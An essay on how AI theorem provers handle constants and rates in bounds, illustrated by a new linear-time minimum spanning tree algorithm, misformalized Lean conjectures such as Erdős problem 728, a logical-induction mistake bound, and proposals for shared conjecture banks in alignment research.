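A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point of a network with the lowest total weight. For a network with n points and m links, the best deterministic algorithm since 2000 took time proportional to m × α(m, n), where α is a function that grows extremely slowly. Cristian writes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the α factor with an O(m)-time algorithm, and credited its main ideas to OpenAI's AI model GPT-6.2 Astra.

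This settled a famous question about rates, but the constant that O(m) omits can easily matter more than a factor of at most 4. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026) reports that, within the same month, L. Eriksson published a bound of 944m on the number of times the algorithm compares the weights of two links, and Bosagh Zadeh, with help from ChatGPT and Codex, then reduced it to 5.824m. The table compares these figures with a 2012 bound for a version of Prim's algorithm, a much older method, on a network of a million points.

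| Bound on comparisons | 2 links per point | 20 links per point |
|---|---|---|
| Prim's algorithm, 2012 version | 33 million | 87 million |
| 944m | 1.9 billion | 19 billion |
| 5.824m | 12 million | 116 million |

With two links per point, the bound of 944m is lower than the 2012 bound only for networks of more than about 2¹²⁵⁷ points, while 5.824m is lower from about 55 points. On denser networks, the 2012 bound can still be better. These bounds count only comparisons and ignore all other computation, including some exhaustive searches. The running time is also O(m), by an older theorem, but nobody has given the constant.

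Bosagh Zadeh also proved that some networks require more than 1.641m comparisons, where the best general lower bound had been m/2. The idea works even for six points with a link between every pair, which makes 15 links. There are ten ways to split the points into two groups of three. We give the links within one group the lowest weights, those within the other group the next lowest, and those between the groups the highest. The finished tree shows which split we chose. For each split, an algorithm still has to make at least 12 comparisons that could go either way, so it must allow for at least 10 × 2¹², or 40,960, different sequences of answers. Fifteen comparisons allow for only 32,768, so some case needs sixteen. For large networks, Bosagh Zadeh repeats the splitting through 40 levels, and a program certifies the constant by calculating to 75 decimal places with rigorous rounding.

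### The costs that remain

Writing out constants therefore seems to have become easy. It is less certain that making them small has too. Going from 944 to 5.824 took a different way of reusing comparisons and a finer analysis, and people did that work because they were competing on that number. Without such competition, a large constant can remain in a machine-checked proof, as 2²¹ does in Sakaue's theorem about learning preferences. Provers can also establish rates without giving constants. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson names as his favourite recent AI result a lower bound proportional to n² × log log n on the work needed to calculate the permanent of an n × n table, a quantity related to the determinant. For n up to a billion, log log n is below 5, so the unstated constant could easily matter more than that factor.

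Failed attempts also cost money. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of running their prover at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, each solved problem would have cost about $12,000 on average. Prices may be falling. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that uses the same 492 integer-sequence conjectures, normally limits its much simpler provers to $50 per conjecture. When the DeepMind prover failed, it often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Someone who asks for an explicit bound could likewise get a proof that depends on an unproved lemma restating the bound.

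AI provers do least to reduce the work of deciding which conjectures to state. However easy proofs become to find, a conjectured bound may still be false, or true but not useful.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended one. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 of them. The project also audited 100 statements of solved problems and found that at least 14 were misformalized. Seven of these stated a different but valid problem that was at least as hard, four couldn't be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended.

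Erdős problem 728 was trivial as originally written because it was missing a limit on size. It asks, roughly, whether there are whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. For given positive numbers ε and C, both a and b must be larger than εn, and a + b must exceed n by more than C × log n. If n is 1, then log n is zero, and a and b can be any two consecutive numbers that are large enough. For example, 3! × 4! is 144, which divides 1! × 6!, or 720. The intended problem rules this out by also keeping a + b − n below another multiple of log n. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists problem 728 among those that AI systems then solved by known methods.

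An alignment theorem can be just as empty if it sets no limit on the size of a constant. Suppose a conjecture states that some learner and constant C exist such that regret is at most C × √T for every horizon T up to a billion turns. If a learner can lose at most 1 per turn, every learner satisfies this with C = 31,623, because T is never more than 31,623 × √T in that range. Removing the limit of a billion turns rules out this trivial proof, but C may still be too large for the bound to be useful. A conjecture that requires only sublinear regret and polynomial running time allows the delaying trick.

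An empty hypothesis, one that nothing satisfies, is harder to spot. One entry in the collection defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. Lean gives each polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any statement about all such polynomials was true. The same could happen with a theorem that begins "Suppose a program gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, and its probabilities add up correctly". Mercier and colleagues proved that no such program exists, so Lean would accept a proof that every such program is safe and also a proof that every such program is dangerous.

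Small errors in the definition of a rate can change which objects a theorem covers. In algebra, a group has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable in n steps is at most C × nᵈ for some C and d. One version of the definition also required this for n = 0, where one element is reachable but C × 0ᵈ is zero unless d is 0. This forced d to be 0 and the bound to be the constant C, so only finite groups qualified, and even the whole numbers under addition did not. The opposite error occurred in a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, about adding together two large sets of numbers. The source meant the claim to hold only for sufficiently large N, a restriction that makes a theorem less useful, but the Lean version omitted it and included N = 1, where the claim is false.

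Sometimes the informal problem is ambiguous. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their prover solved two Erdős problems using one meaning of "density", then solved them again after people corrected the problems to specify another. The prover also settled a problem on Green's list for real-valued functions before Green clarified that he meant complex-valued ones. Numerical work then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the prover verified the counterexample.

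*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that DeepMind graded 200 AI-written solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". It presents complete Lean proofs as the solution, but they solve only part of the problem because the statement being proved may itself be wrong.

### An illustration: counting wrong prices

The following example is an illustration, not a published problem. Logical inductors assign daily prices to sentences, which are interpreted as probabilities. By one theorem, the price of every provable sentence tends to 1, but the theorem does not constrain prices during the first trillion days.

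A builder might ask for a program that takes any sentence and any margin and returns a deadline. If the sentence is provable, its price must stay within that margin of $1 after the deadline. The program has to return a deadline for every sentence, because the builder doesn't know in advance which ones are provable. The conjecture that such a program exists is false, because the program would solve the halting problem.

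The deadline could instead depend on the length of the proof. Suppose we require that, if a sentence has a proof of ℓ characters, its price stays above 99 cents from day ℓ onwards. A reasoner can meet this requirement by spending day n checking every string of up to n characters, pricing each sentence it has proved at $1 and everything else at 50 cents. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, day 20 alone takes about 10⁴⁰ checks. This reasoner never learns a pattern, yet an AI prover could return it as a solution, with a very short proof that it meets the requirement.

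Logical induction is interesting because it learns to assign high prices to theorems that follow a pattern before they are proved, so the next version of the conjecture should count mistakes. Suppose an efficient program outputs one theorem each day, and the deductive process releases each theorem d days later. A mistake is a day on which the price of that day's theorem is below 1 − ε. The conjecture would bound the total number of mistakes in terms of the length of the program, the delay d and the margin ε.

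A reasoner can still satisfy this bound trivially by pricing every sentence at $1, since it then makes no mistakes. To exclude it, the same bound must also apply to programs that output refutable sentences, with any price above ε counting as a mistake. Another reasoner could run the deductive process ahead of time and look up the answers. We can exclude it by requiring the bound to hold for any consistent list of facts, released day by day, when the reasoner doesn't know the rule behind the list.

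For this version, *Logical Induction* proves only that the number of mistakes is finite. But its algorithm, with two changes, appears to give an explicit bound. The first change is to weight each trader by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is now its length in bits in a code for which these weights total at most 1. The second is to admit all traders of up to n bits on day n. Now divide the days into d + 1 groups by taking every (d + 1)th day, so that each theorem is released before the next day in its group. In each group, a trader starts with $1 and buys as many shares as it has dollars whenever that day's theorem costs less than 1 − ε. (It buys proportionally fewer at higher prices, to keep its strategy continuous.) Each mistake then multiplies its money by at least 1 + ε. By the same accounting as before, the trader can't gain more than 6 × 2^ℓ dollars. So after the first ℓ days, the number of mistakes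 is at most

(d + 1) × ln(1 + 6 × 2^ℓ) / ln(1 + ε)

A trader that sells instead of buying gives the same bound for refutable sentences.

For a 1,000-bit trader, a delay of ten days and a margin of ten cents, the bound is about 80,000 mistakes. At one sentence a day, this allows a mistake every day for about 220 years. With the original weights, the bound for the same trader could exceed 10³⁰⁰.

The dependence on program length looks unavoidable. Suppose the released facts are the results of fair coin tosses, and the program has several hundred of them built in and outputs the true ones. A reasoner whose prices for "heads" and "tails" add to $1 will price the true result at 50 cents or less about half the time. The program can also repeat each result in different words until the deductive process releases it, which multiplies the mistakes by the delay. The upper bound is then within a factor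 of about 15 of the number of mistakes any such reasoner must make, not counting the bits the program uses for anything besides storing the results.

But if the delay grows over time, the argument limits only the number of episodes of error, and each episode can last as long as the wait for a proof. The bound also doesn't limit how much computing the reasoner uses. A version for a reasoner with a fixed amount of computing per day would be more useful, but remains open.

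### A procedure for writing conjectures

It makes sense to give the prover the limit, the rate and the constants as separate conjectures, so that each answer is informative. If they are combined and the constant is slightly too small, the whole statement is false, and we may learn nothing about the limit from refuting it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, notes that a false conjecture is still a usable task because the prover can prove its negation. In the example above, refuting the computable deadline suggested letting the deadline depend on the length of the proof.

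A conjecture that asks for a constant should specify what counts as an answer. Formal Conjectures lets a statement leave a blank for a number, which the prover fills in and then proves correct. Lean can check the proof, but not whether the answer is informative. A prover asked for a constant that works might define C as the smallest such constant, without giving its value. Requiring an ordinary decimal number prevents this. The type of number also matters, because in Lean 1/2 equals 0 if 1 and 2 are whole numbers.

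Each upper bound should come with a request for a lower bound, to show how much a better proof could improve it. For spanning trees, the constants in the upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of about 3.5, so a better proof could improve the worst-case bound only a little.

A conjecture should include realistic parameters from the start. For stated numbers of options and outcomes, a builder could ask for an average regret below 0.01 after a billion rounds, instead of regret proportional to √T. GPT-6 Astra improved the rate of the efficient algorithm for robust bandits, but the result would not have met this request, because the bound is still vacuous at a billion rounds even in the smallest case. A prover that fails to meet such a request may still find a better proof than if it had been asked only for a rate.

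Before accepting a statement, its writer should try to satisfy it trivially, and a prover can help. Tsoukalas and colleagues required their prover to show that each formal definition of an integer sequence gave the right first few terms before it attempted the conjecture. Over a third of the entries in Formal Conjectures are tests of this kind or basic facts about definitions. The project also runs provers on its open problems to look for both proofs and disproofs, and most of the results reveal a misformalization. In alignment, the equivalent tests would use agents whose behaviour people already understand. A definition of successful learning should include an ordinary bandit algorithm and exclude one that does nothing for 2ⁿ turns. The writer should also ask for a proof that something satisfies all the hypotheses at once.

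These tests can rule out some definitions of "safe" or "honest" that clearly don't match what people mean by those words, but none of them can show that a definition does match.

### Question banks

Formal Conjectures proposes that researchers submit statements to one shared collection, where every AI system can attempt them, instead of approaching each company's prover separately. Levine's MAIS problems, which include the one about proof length for cooperating programs, are a similar collection for alignment. A public collection is convenient, and it also commits researchers to a statement before anyone has a proof. An author who writes the formal statement after the proof can adjust it, even unintentionally, to fit what the proof establishes.

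One objection is that a bank favours questions that are easy to formalize. Number theory and combinatorics make up more than half of Formal Conjectures, partly because Lean's mathematical library covers them well. Contributors have already had to write 251 files of missing definitions and basic results. Alignment theorists would need agreed definitions of agents, environments and traps before they could state most of their questions, but they disagree about which definitions are right, as Taylor's debate with Kosoy shows. A bank assembled quickly might contain mostly bandit problems and games between small programs.

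Another objection is that the labels in a bank can mislead. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an "open" Erdős problem that turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading DeepMind's 13 successes on 700 supposedly open Erdős problems as a success rate, because the system found some of the solutions in the literature. If an alignment bank reported only how many entries provers had solved, solutions to easy or badly worded questions could look like progress in safety.

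Fixing statements in advance is also awkward when a field is still working out what to ask. Attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 showed that the original question needed several extra conditions. Formal Conjectures freezes numbered versions for comparing provers and puts corrections into the next version. A bank of alignment conjectures could do the same, and each entry could list the empty solutions already found and the parameter values at which an answer would be useful.
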